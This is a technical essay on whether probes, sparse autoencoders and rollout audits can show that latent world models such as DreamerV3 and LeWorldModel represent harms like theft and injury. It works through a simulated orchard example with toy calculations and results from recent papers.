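*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (August 2026) shows that probe scores can reveal little about behaviour. It compared four versions of LeWorldModel on a block-pushing task. The planner simulates many action sequences and picks the one whose final latent state is closest to the latent state of a goal image. Three versions had extra training losses, such as one for predicting which action led from one latent state to the next (the inverse loss) or one for predicting which action a demonstrator took on the way to a goal.

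| Extra training losses | Probe $R^2$, task state | Probe $R^2$, actions | Rank correlation of imagined and real costs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| Inverse | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| Inverse, goal, and stand-ins for reward and value | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| Inverse and goal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The probe scores differ by no more than about 0.03, while the success rates span 43 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the planner's reliance on distances in the latent space, which have little effect on a linear probe. Suppose one coordinate encodes the block's position and another the robot arm's, and the goal is at 0 on both. Plan A puts the block at its goal and leaves the arm 1 unit away, while plan B puts the arm at its goal and leaves the block 3 units away. The planner correctly picks A, because A's distance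 is 1 and B's is 3. If we multiply the arm's coordinate by 10, A's distance becomes 10 and the planner picks B. A linear probe would still recover both positions, because it can divide one of its weights by 10.

Distances can't be the whole explanation, though, because the version with only the inverse loss ranked plans at least as well as the best version and still succeeded far less often. The study also ran training only once for each version, and the table shows results after a single pass through the data. After ten passes, the best version reached 98.7%, only 2.7 points above the published figure for LeWorldModel, so a large part of the gap comes from how quickly the models learn.

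Maes and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a two-room navigation task, where LeWorldModel matched or beat another model on every probe but planned worse. Dreamer's actor is a trained network that can reweight the latent coordinates, so poor distances in the latent space should affect it less.

### Why use linear probes at all?

Despite these problems, a linear probe is still a sensible place to start. For Dreamer's 1,536 inputs, it has 1,537 parameters, compared with about 205,000 for an MLP probe with layers of 128 and 64 units. With a penalty on its weights, it is fairly hard to overfit, which matters if the data contain only a few dozen collisions. It is also more selective than an MLP probe, as the ELMo results show.

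Probes of any kind take little compute to run, because the network has already computed the latent state. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) detected requests for help with cyberattacks using probes that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model. (Their best probes were more complex than linear ones.) Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

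Linear probes also make it easy to compare models, provided that each gets the same amount of labelled data. *PhyLatent* (2026) probed its own model and LeWorldModel for the state of a cube-moving task. With all the training data, the $R^2$ was 0.87 for PhyLatent and 0.74 for LeWorldModel, but with 1% of the data it was 0.61 and 0.27. A single score would have missed how much more readily a probe can extract the state from PhyLatent. (That is partly by design, since PhyLatent's training used related physical targets.)

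The best argument for linear probes may be that they provide directions for changing what a model does, as with the discs in Othello-GPT. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested eight language models on keeping track of which facts went with which entity. Whenever a probe's answer disagreed with the model's, the researchers edited the activations towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models, so they must have contained better information than their answers showed.

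### Do probes survive a change of conditions?

A harm probe fitted in one orchard might have to work in another, with different players or scenery. Most of the recent evidence on whether probes transfer like this comes from language models, and much of it is discouraging. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable, and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the better probes scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 on a dataset left out of its training, and about 0.3 when trained only on other tasks.

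Another probe also scored 0.63 on familiar data but fell to 0.17 on the left-out dataset, so a standard test could not have distinguished the two probes. The model's probability for its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 throughout and beat nearly every probe once conditions changed.

Probes trained on the new data could still recover the information, so the hidden states still contained it, but how those states related to correctness had changed. An orchard probe could fail in the same way.

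Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that generalising broadly required both a better probe design and more varied training data. Mahato and Ren trained a probe on episodes in which a black rectangle covered part of the robot's view. Its AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.689 when the image shifted sideways instead. A probe may also fail on imagined states, as the MuZero experiment on MountainCar suggested, so *Where World Models Break* (2026) attributes the failures it finds to the model and the probe together.

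*Legible Failures* provides some contrary evidence. A frozen probe kept its advantage over the models' own confidence in all six models tested when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference, and in five of the six when they combined two of these changes. These changes are narrower than moving to a new task, which may explain much of the difference from Stacey and colleagues' results.

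A probe's score can fall because the new conditions provide less information, even if neither the probe nor the model has got worse. Garg tested this with transformers that combine the results of simulated studies, for which the best score any predictor could reach can be calculated. When the studies became noisier, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the best possible score fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline barely changed, going from 78% to 82%. A harm probe would also score lower in a foggy orchard, even if the world model encoded everything that the frames still showed.

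## What does a failed linear probe show?

Theft depends on whether two facts match, as in the earlier example of the apple that changed hands, so a linear probe can miss it even if the latent state contains both facts. If a linear probe for theft scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of stolen and rightfully held apples, the world model may still distinguish the two.

Suppose an orchard has two agents, Red and Blue. Let $k$ be +1 if Red holds a certain apple and −1 if Blue does, and let $o$ be +1 if Red owns it and −1 if Blue does. An apple counts as stolen if its holder doesn't own it.

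| Holder | Owner | $k$ | $o$ | $ko$ | Stolen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | +1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| Red | Blue | +1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| Blue | Red | −1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| Blue | Blue | −1 | −1 | +1 | No |

Now suppose the latent state encodes the two facts additively:

$$s = s_0 + k\,u + o\,v$$

Here $s_0$ is a fixed vector, and $u$ and $v$ point in different directions. One linear probe can recover the holder perfectly, and another can recover the owner. Theft is $t = -ko$, which is +1 for a stolen apple. If all four rows are equally common, the average of $t \cdot k$ is zero, because $t \cdot k = -k^2 o = -o$ and $o$ averages to zero. The average of $t \cdot o$ is zero for the same reason. Theft is therefore uncorrelated with every coordinate of $s$, so ridge and logistic regression both set all their weights to zero and give every apple the same score.

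A hand-placed threshold can do slightly better by flagging only the apples that Red took from Blue. It then classifies three of the four rows correctly but misses every theft by Blue. The AUC is 0.5 for any choice of weights.

Adding the product $ko$ as an extra input solves the problem, because the probe then needs only one negative weight. In practice we wouldn't know which coordinates to multiply, and Dreamer's 1,536 coordinates form about 1.2 million pairs. Fitting one linear probe for the holder and one for the owner, then checking whether their predictions differ, is easier. If each probe is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the comparison is right when both are right or both are wrong, or $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, the comparison is right only 68% of the time.

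A linear probe's success also depends on which cases are in the data. If Red steals and Blue never does, the third row disappears, and $k - o$ is 2 for stolen apples and 0 for the rest. A linear probe would then separate the two perfectly, but it would fail once Blue stole an apple. To detect only our own agent's thefts, we can restrict the data to moments when it holds an apple. The holder is then fixed, so theft depends only on the owner.

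A network may also compute the product itself. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that linear probes can often read this kind of combination from trained models. That creates the opposite risk. If we fit an owner probe only on apples that Red holds, "Blue owns it" and "it is stolen" are the same label, and a probe that learned to detect theft would give the wrong owner whenever Blue was the holder. In the paper's toy network, reading the combination took weights about 2.4 times as large as reading a single fact, so penalising large weights would favour a probe that reads the owner.

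### Facts in an unexpected form or place

Researchers sometimes infer too much from a weak linear probe. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied the same kind of agent as Bush and colleagues did. The agent often walks in circles early in a level, and about 75% of these circles disappear if it gets extra computation first, so it seems to circle to gain time. A linear probe for whether the agent was in a circle had an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The paper takes this to suggest that the network doesn't represent being in a circle.

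That may be right, but the probe clearly beat the baseline. Linear probes are also bad at detecting relations, and being in a circle is a relation between the agent's positions at different times, much as theft is a relation between holder and owner. An MLP probe would have been a fairer test.

The same paper shows that a probe can do worse because it reads too little of the state. Probes of a whole layer predicted the agent's own value estimate with an $R^2$ of at least 0.977, while probes that read one map square at a time got between 0.41 and 0.79.

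Pasukonis and colleagues compared how well probes of different depths predicted the wall layout of the small Memory Maze. The linear probe did badly. Accuracy rose with depth up to four layers, and further layers added little. A test on an untrained RSSM showed that probe depth alone couldn't produce the map.

The labels partly explain why the linear probe failed. They describe walls on a fixed map, while the agent sees walls relative to itself. A wall two squares ahead is on square 5 if the agent stands on square 3 and faces east, but on square 1 if it faces west. The probe therefore had to combine the latent state with the agent's position and heading. A linear probe can only add the two, so its weight on "wall two squares ahead" is the same wherever the agent stands. A linear probe might have done better with labels relative to the agent, as linear probes did with "mine" and "yours" in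 Othello-GPT.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis found an even clearer case in DreamerV3. The study tested which parts of the latent state let a probe recover the current values of two task quantities. It used four checkpoints, with 2,048 starting states for each.

| What the probe read | Checkpoints passed, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Posterior's logits | 4 |
| Posterior's probabilities | 2 |
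| Sampled $z$ | 0 |
| Most likely $z$ | 0 |
| $h$ | 0 |
| $h$ and sampled $z$ together | 0 |

Logits are the numbers that the network converts into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Vakalis centred the logits by subtracting their mean. We can recover the centred logits exactly from the probabilities by taking logarithms and subtracting the mean, so the first two rows of the table contain the same information. Yet at two checkpoints the probe passed with one and failed with the other. Converting logits to probabilities compresses large differences. For a variable with two outcomes, doubling the gap between the logits from 4 to 8 only raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.9997, a change that can easily be lost in a weighted sum.

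Sampling does lose information. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will be missing from 1,024 samples about 90% of the time, and in a follow-up even 1,024 samples per state didn't pass in every run. The failure of $h$ has a different explanation. Because $h_t$ precedes the current frame, it can contain only a forecast of the current quantities, but it could still record earlier events, such as who filled a basket an hour ago.

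A failure in this table means that the probe missed a threshold fixed in advance, though it may still have beaten chance. Vakalis notes that a nonlinear decoder might still find the information. To find out whether the model ever detects a theft, it makes sense to probe the logits as well as $h$ and the sampled $z$. Dreamer's actor receives $h$ and the sampled $z$ but not the logits, so to find out whether it could respond to the theft, we should probe those two inputs. We should use an MLP as well as a linear probe, because the actor has hidden layers.

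### Codes based on magnitude

Treating a failed linear probe as proof that a feature is absent assumes the strong linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode every feature as a direction. The weak version is only that they encode some features this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists several counterexamples to the strong version, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. It also warns that evidence about one feature doesn't carry over to another. A world model might encode positions linearly and owners in some other way. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing a feature linearly from being able to read it linearly.

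One of the survey's counterexamples comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them, then fitted probes to the state at the end of the input.

| Probe | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
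| Linear | 1% | 1% | 31% | 99% |
| MLP | 2% | 4% | 55% | 100% |
| Designed for magnitude codes | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so their state must have contained the symbols even though both standard probes failed. These networks stored a given symbol along the same direction at every position in the sequence and encoded the position in the vector's magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation.

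Suppose Red or Blue fills three baskets in turn, with $a_i = +1$ if Red filled basket $i$ and −1 if Blue did. A network could store all three facts in one number:

$$s = a_1 + 0.4\,a_2 + 0.16\,a_3$$

The sign of $s$ shows who filled the first basket, because the other two terms add up to at most 0.56. If we subtract $a_1$, the sign of the remainder shows who filled the second, and so on. A linear probe can only set a threshold on $s$. It can identify who filled the first basket every time, but the second at most 75% of the time and the third at most 62.5%.

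To test whether the networks used this code, Csordás and colleagues swapped one symbol for another at the size used for its place in the sequence. The two smallest networks then repeated the edited sequence 83% and 87% of the time. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each place never worked on these two networks. The code saves space, since a 64-unit network would otherwise need about 300 distinguishable directions, one for each symbol in each place.

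Dreamer's recurrent network is also gated, but magnitude codes seem unlikely to hide ownership from a linear probe there. The GRUs learned these codes only when each symbol they output was fed back as input, which let them remove symbols from the state one at a time. Without that feedback, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences from 64-unit networks. Dreamer's heads have to read everything from a single state at once, which is closer to the case without feedback. Csordás and colleagues also concede that magnitude codes suit recalling a sequence in order, not looking up an arbitrary item. However, modelling an orchard requires remembering far more than nine symbols, so the pressure to save space could be greater.

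Later work suggests that the codes can be even more complicated. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a 128-unit recurrent network that repeats English words. The network's encoding of a sound shrinks and rotates the later the sound comes in the word. When they edited real words into made-up ones, edits that included the rotation worked 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the original onion method and at most 17% for edits to separate subspaces. The 72% rose to 87% when they excluded words with sound combinations absent from the training words. An edit that writes a theft into the latent state might likewise fail if the agent never encountered a theft in training. These results come from a single network, and nobody seems to have looked for such codes in an RSSM.

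### Does a deep probe read a fact or compute it?

An MLP probe can detect theft in the additive latent state, but its success would show only that the state contains the holder and the owner, because the probe itself compares the two.

To tell whether the world model makes the comparison itself, we can use a test set in which all four combinations are equally common. If the model has computed theft, a linear probe on its latent states should succeed, and should do better than a linear probe on the raw frames or on the latent states of an untrained copy. If only the MLP probe succeeds, and it does no better than comparing the predictions of two linear probes, we have no evidence that the model combined the facts.

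The Memory Maze results are similarly ambiguous. Training put the information into the RSSM, but the RSSM may store either a map or a record of past views from which the four-layer probe computes a map.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that good controls may justify nonlinear probes despite the risk of memorisation. But even interventions don't fully settle whether a probe has learned the task itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) fitted maps from a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, then tested them by editing those variables. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the network's performance was changing. Linear maps' scores stayed closer to the network's performance but sometimes exceeded it, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

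Instead of choosing one probe, we can measure how much information a given class of probes can use. For a class $\mathcal{V}$, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(s \to y) = H(y) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(y \mid s)\big]$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the latent state. In the theft example $H(y)$ is 1 bit. Linear probes can use 0 bits of information about theft and MLP probes can use the full bit. Ordinary mutual information can't increase as a network processes its input, but usable information can. A layer that multiplied $k$ by $o$ would raise the linear figure from 0 to 1 without learning anything new about the orchard.

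Description length reflects how much data a probe needs to learn to predict the labels. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels one by one to someone who already has the latent states. Before each label is sent, the sender and receiver both fit a probe to the labels sent so far, and the label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives it. Without the latent states, 1,000 balanced theft labels take 1,000 bits. A probe that gives the first 100 labels a probability of 1/2 each and then predicts perfectly reduces the total to about 100 bits. A probe that needs 800 examples before it predicts perfectly reduces it only to about 800, although both probes end up with the same accuracy.

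A short description length suggests that the fact is easy to extract, but no particular length separates a probe that reads the fact from the latent state from one that computes it. Comparing two clean coordinates is easy, so an MLP probe might learn to do it from a few dozen examples. Description length is more useful for comparisons, such as between a trained and an untrained RSSM.

### Sparse autoencoders

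Every probe so far needs a label, and a poor choice of label can make it fail. A sparse autoencoder needs none. As *Position* (2025) explains, it learns to reconstruct its input from a longer list of numbers, of which only a few may be nonzero at once. Applied to a latent state $s$, a common version computes

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Ws + b), \qquad \hat{s} = Dc + d$$

and minimises $\lVert s - \hat{s} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$, where the second term pushes most of $c$ to zero. The researcher then looks at when each unit of $c$ is active and tries to work out what it stands for.

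If the autoencoder had one unit that was active only when Red held Blue's apple, and another that was active only when Blue held Red's, theft would be easy to read as the sum of the two. But as with a deep probe, the autoencoder may have combined the facts itself. Given the additive state, it can reconstruct each of the four combinations with one active unit instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours a unit per combination even if the world model never combined the facts.

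Results on recurrent states are mixed. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 channels at each map square. Every interpretable feature the autoencoders found was already present in a single channel, and their features for the agent's next move had F1 scores 5.9% lower on average than the channels did. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found most of the channels interpretable by inspection, so there may have been little for an autoencoder to separate in this network.

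Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, adapted sparse autoencoders to language models whose recurrent state is a matrix. Each learned feature has the same form as the updates that the model writes to its state, so Young could replace a real update with a feature and measure the effect on the model's predictions. In a small model, replacing the update changed the predictions less than deleting it did at 92.4% of the positions tested. Comparison with deletion is a fairly weak test, but the features usually did better than random ones as well. In a larger model, the same procedure did no better than chance. Fewer than 1% of features reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed, so a "theft" feature found in one run would need to be confirmed in others.

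Another option is to make the world model itself sparse, as *LpWM* (2026) does with a joint-embedding model. The set of active units encodes the kind of dynamics currently in force, and their activation levels encode the continuous details. If each combination of holder and owner had its own set of active units, a linear probe could read theft directly. But an apple's owner affects the dynamics only if somebody reacts to the theft, so such a model might not learn to separate stolen apples from others.

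### Testing for absence

The most direct way to test whether a fact is missing from the latent state is to compare two episodes, without using a probe. We can script the episodes to differ only in whether Red or Blue fills a basket, then give the world model identical frames and actions from that point on, with the same random draws. If the two latent states become identical, no probe of any kind can recover who filled the basket. If they stay different, the state has kept some trace of the event, although the trace may be too faint or irregular to identify the owner in other episodes.

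When the states differ but every probe fails, a positive control can show whether the task or the probe's design is the obstacle. In Memory Maze, a network trained directly on the wall labels scored nearly perfectly in the small maze, which ruled out both. Suppose a world model trained on owner labels passed the same test, while an ordinary one failed with linear and MLP probes of $h$, the sampled $z$ and the logits. It would then be reasonable to conclude that ordinary training hadn't preserved the owner in any form these probes could use.

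## Do imagined futures carry the right consequences?

Counterfactual harm depends on how the result of an action compares with what would have happened otherwise, so even a perfect probe of a neighbour's health in the current latent state doesn't measure it. Depletion also lies in the future. To find out whether a world model captures either one, we have to probe its imagined rollouts.

The simplest experiment starts two rollouts from the same latent state. The agent rams a neighbour in one and stands still in the other. A probe estimates the neighbour's health from the last imagined state of each rollout, and the difference between the two estimates is the imagined harm. If the estimates are 7 after ramming and 10 after standing still, the imagined harm is 3. If both estimates are 10 but the real collision reduces the neighbour's health by 3, either the model failed to predict the damage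 or the probe failed to detect it in the imagined state.

### Comparing imagined effects with real ones

In August 2026, Vakalis published an audit that helps locate such errors. It takes many real situations, runs several alternative action sequences from each in the simulator, and gives the same sequences to the world model. It then makes three checks in order.

1. Can a linear probe read the quantity from the latent states of real frames?
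2. Can the same probe detect the real effect of an action? The model encodes the real frames that follow two different actions, and the difference between the probe's readings has to match the real difference.
3. Does the imagined effect match the real one? The model imagines both action sequences without new frames, and the probe reads the two imagined endpoints.

A probe can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose health is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, which gives it a variance of 10. If the probe's typical error is 1 point, its $R^2$ is 0.9. But if the errors of two readings are independent, the difference between the readings has a typical error of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ points, which is larger than a 1-point injury. If either of the first two checks fails, Vakalis doesn't interpret the third.

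The table gives the $R^2$ for each check. Cheetah is a simulated running robot, and the quantity checked is its torso speed after five steps. In Finger Spin, a robot finger spins a hinged object, and the quantity checked is the hinge's speed. PreJEPA is a joint-embedding model that predicts the features of a frozen image encoder.

| Task and model | Current quantity | Real effect | Imagined effect |
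|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 checkpoints) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 training runs) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 training runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel's imagined effects were much worse than predicting that the actions made no difference. Yet its latent state as a whole moved in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. The error was in the part of the change that the probe reads, which was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. We can check that this accounts for the scores. If imagined effects are $g$ times as large as the real ones and have a cosine similarity of $c$ with them, then, measured against predicting no effect,

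$$R^2 = 1 - (1 - 2gc + g^2) = 2gc - g^2$$

With $c = 0$, values of $g$ from 1.7 to 2.6 give scores from −2.9 to −6.8, close to the range in the table. PreJEPA's scores near zero aren't much of an achievement, because its imagined effects were too small. Under the same formula, a model that imagines hardly any effect scores about zero even if it has the direction wrong.

In the orchard, an error like LeWorldModel's could make a harm probe indicate injuries when our agent stands still and none when it rams someone. An error like PreJEPA's would make every action look nearly harmless.

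The Cheetah result for LeWorldModel is limited because the probe could detect only a small part of the real effects. But in all 11 models, the probe made larger errors on imagined endpoints than on real ones, so its general weakness can't explain the whole gap between them. The probe may still have been inaccurate on some imagined states, since Vakalis fitted it only on real ones.

The audit doesn't establish whether DreamerV3 imagines consequences correctly. Only the posterior's logits reliably passed the first check, and they require a real frame. Vakalis did not test or certify the model's rollouts. A later audit of TD-MPC2 also stopped early because all 24 combinations of model, data and action size failed one of the first two checks. An audit of harm could easily stop at those checks too.

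### High reward with poor predictions

A model that predicts rewards well may still get other consequences wrong, so good reward prediction can't replace the audit. Vakalis tested this on five released sizes of TD-MPC2, using a coarser measure called operator error, which is the gap between the outcome a probe reads from the imagined state and the real outcome. Across the five sizes, the return on Cheetah fell as operator error rose, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while the error in predicted rewards stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model had some of the best reward predictions but the worst operator error and a very low return.

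The largest model shows that a model can predict rewards accurately and still get consequences wrong, though five related models on one task can't establish a general rule. The result also fits the earlier argument about value equivalence. Vakalis found that when the operator score counted only what matters for value, it ranked the models in the same order as a standard measure of value error. The additional errors were in facts that value doesn't depend on, and an injury to a bystander would often be such a fact.

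LeWorldModel did very badly in the matched audit, but it had less than half the operator error of TD-MPC2 on the same task. This comparison is rough because the two models received different kinds of input. The results may differ because operator error measures how well a model predicts the outcome, while the audit measures how well it predicts the difference an action makes. Suppose eight agents reduce the orchard from 60 apples to 40, and 42 would have remained if our agent had picked nothing. A model that predicts 41 in both cases is off by only one apple each time but misses our agent's effect completely.

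Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (October 2026) approach the problem by defining a faithful world model. Leaving aside the first few steps, when the model has little context, it has to meet two conditions:

$$\hat{f}(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1} \qquad\qquad z_t = z'_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = s'_{t'}$$

Here $z$ is the whole latent state, $s$ is the true state of the environment, and $\hat{f}$ is the learned dynamics. The first condition requires the imagined next state to equal the one the model would infer from the real next observation. A model that distinguishes injured from uninjured bystanders still violates this condition if it predicts that ramming never hurts anyone. The second condition requires different situations to have different latent states. A model violates it if it gives the same latent state whether a bystander is injured or not.

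To measure violations of the first condition, they compute latent rollout consistency:

$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat{z}_H)$$

The model imagines $H$ steps using recorded actions to get $\hat{z}_H$, and separately infers $z_H$ from the real observations. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. An almost empty latent state could also score well because it is easy to predict, so probes test the second condition separately.

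DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel were trained on three simple control tasks, four times per condition. The probes recovered most of the physical state. Their errors were mostly 0–7% of the shuffled-label control's error for positions and 3–22% for velocities. The rollouts were much less accurate. On CartPole, where a cart has to swing a pole upright, consistency after ten steps was 64% for DreamerV3 and 30% for TD-MPC2 when they learned from images, compared with 95% and 97% when they learned from the physical state. Both image-based agents still earned high rewards.

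They can do this partly because the rest of the agent makes up for bad dynamics. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy heads and planned with its frozen dynamics alone, the versions with physical inputs still reached their usual return of about 900. The image-based versions reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. DreamerV3's actor gets an updated latent state after every real frame, so it may never have to rely on a long rollout during play.

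A model's rollouts can also be consistent while its planner earns little reward. LeWorldModel's consistency on CartPole images was 97%, but its planner earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when the model received the physical state. Swinging the pole up takes more steps than the model could predict accurately.

To see whether the result held more widely, they tested a single TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks. Reward and consistency after 30 steps were essentially uncorrelated across the tasks (−0.11), and on most of the walking tasks the model earned close to the maximum reward with a consistency near zero. Consistency was also lower in tasks with more state variables, and an orchard full of agents has many such variables.

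### Drift towards familiar states

Errors in imagined states may also be systematic. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained RSSMs on four movement tasks, with an extra decoder for the positions of the robot's body. They compared 50-step imagined rollouts with the same actions run in the simulator, and the errors in position grew steadily. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to move into regions of the latent space that the training data covered well, even when the simulated robot did something else. This happened with both continuous latent states and the categorical kind that DreamerV3 uses.

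Berger and colleagues trained five separate networks to predict the next latent state, expecting them to disagree where the model was unreliable. Disagreement was high at the start of the unfamiliar rollouts but soon fell to the level of familiar ones while the physical error kept growing, so this common warning sign failed to detect the problem. The evidence that rollouts are drawn towards familiar regions comes mostly from two-dimensional plots of the latent space, but the measurements of error and disagreement don't depend on those plots.

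A harm probe could read every imagined state correctly and still lead to the wrong conclusion, because the injury can disappear from the rollout. Suppose injured neighbours are rare in the training data, and each imagined step has a 10% chance of slipping into a more familiar state where the neighbour is healthy. After DreamerV3's usual 16 steps, only $0.9^{16} \approx 19\%$ of rollouts would still contain the injury, and the probe would correctly report a healthy neighbour in the rest. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a world model imagines a car jumping out of a hazard that was absent from the training data.

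Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, also link errors in imagined futures to thin data. They trained a 350-million-parameter model in the style of Dreamer 4 on 200 tasks, and its errors were concentrated in situations that the data rarely covered. They are more optimistic than Berger and colleagues about warning signs, because the variation between several imagined next states tracked the error in 24-frame sequences. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since Berger and colleagues studied a different architecture over longer rollouts.

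Hansen and Wang describe a kind of failure in which the imagined future looks plausible but hardly depends on the action. Our two rollouts would then end in almost the same state, and the imagined harm would be close to zero whatever our agent did. They test for this by shuffling the actions between sequences. If the prediction error barely changes, the model's predictions depend little on the actions. This test would be worth running on collisions specifically, because the predictions could depend on the action for walking and picking but not for ramming.

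The choice of actions also matters because an agent's usual actions can hide its model's errors. When Lu and colleagues let agents play inside their own Pong models, the rollouts looked consistent. Problems such as the vanishing ball showed up only when an independent controller chose the actions. A peaceful orchard agent's usual actions would probably also keep its model in familiar situations, but to measure harm we need the rollout in which the agent rams someone.

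Imagined rewards can also be wrong, and they are usually too high. Berger and colleagues found that their RSSMs overestimated rewards in imagination, apparently because the robot was often doing well in the familiar states. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, preprint, March 2026) reports a much larger gap for DreamerV3 in a maze where a four-legged robot is rarely rewarded. After 500,000 training steps, the average imagined reward was 1.50, compared with 0.03 in the agent's stored experience, and the agent's return in the real maze was still below 0.05. The gap almost disappeared in a version with frequent rewards.

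Part of the difference could arise because imagined rewards come from the current policy and stored rewards from earlier ones, but the near-zero real return suggests that most of the imagined reward was illusory. Khassanov also reports that the divergence between prior and posterior fell about 50,000 steps before the gap opened, with a correlation of −0.91. This is weak evidence for an early warning, since any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Khassanov predicts a 14-fold improvement from three proposed remedies but hasn't yet tested this.

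The maze is a useful comparison for harm because reward there is rare, as injuries are in the orchard. Berger's results suggest that a model may leave out rare events, while Khassanov's suggest that it may imagine them far too often. A harm probe's errors on imagined states may therefore include false alarms as well as missed injuries.

### The same circumstances with a different action

Even a model that predicts the probability of every outcome perfectly may not be enough to determine whether an action did harm. Suppose half of all neighbours get hurt when the agent shoves them, and half get hurt when it stands still. The same neighbours might be hurt either way, in which case the shove does no harm, or the shove might hurt exactly those who would otherwise have been fine. Ordinary experience looks the same in both cases, because we only observe what happened after the action the agent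 took.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no amount of such data and no increase in model size can settle the question without further assumptions. Using the same random draws in both of Dreamer's rollouts doesn't help either, because nothing in training ensures that a given draw represents the same hidden circumstances under both actions.

The paper proposes a correction that uses the outcome we did observe:

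$$\hat{y}' = y + (m' - m)$$

Here $y$ is the observed outcome, $m$ is the model's average prediction for the action the agent took, $m'$ is its average prediction for the alternative, and $\hat{y}'$ is the estimated outcome of the alternative. For example, suppose a neighbour has 10 health, our agent's shove removes 3, and a third agent independently attacks half the time, removing another 3. The model predicts an average health of 5.5 after a shove and 8.5 if our agent stands still. If we observe 7 after a shove, the estimate for standing still is $7 + 8.5 - 5.5 = 10$. This is correct, because a health of 7 means that the third agent didn't attack.

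The correction fails when our action changes what the third agent does. Suppose the shove always moves the neighbour out of the third agent's reach. Health after a shove is then always 7, and the average for standing still is 8.5 as before. The correction estimates that the neighbour would have had $7 + 8.5 - 7 = 8.5$ health if we had stood still, so the estimated harm is 1.5. The actual harm is 0 if the third agent was about to attack and 3 if it wasn't.

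The correction raised the $R^2$ for counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96% in four physical simulators where the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, such as a boat's engine and a current. *Counterfactual World Models* also shows that the correction can fail when objects touch, and most harm in our orchard comes from collisions and from how other agents react to them. Replaying the simulator still gives the researcher correct labels, but the world model may have had no way to learn them.

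### Other agents and slow damage

The audits and rollout tests cover only a few models and mostly simple physics. Vakalis looked five steps ahead, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider 30, and Berger and colleagues 50. None of these tasks contains another agent that makes its own decisions.

The nearest test with several decision-makers uses language models. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained them to predict the next board in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. The best model predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time when given everyone's orders and 20.8% when given only one player's. In the phases where armies move and fight, accuracy fell from 30.8% to 1.8%, about the same as the accuracy from assuming that the other players do nothing. Larger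 models and longer histories helped little.

Dreamer doesn't read orders as text, so we can infer little from these percentages about how well it would do. But we could make the same comparison in the orchard by training one world model that receives every agent's actions and another that receives only our agent's. If the first imagines injuries correctly and the second doesn't, the difficulty is in predicting what the neighbours will do rather than in learning what a collision does.

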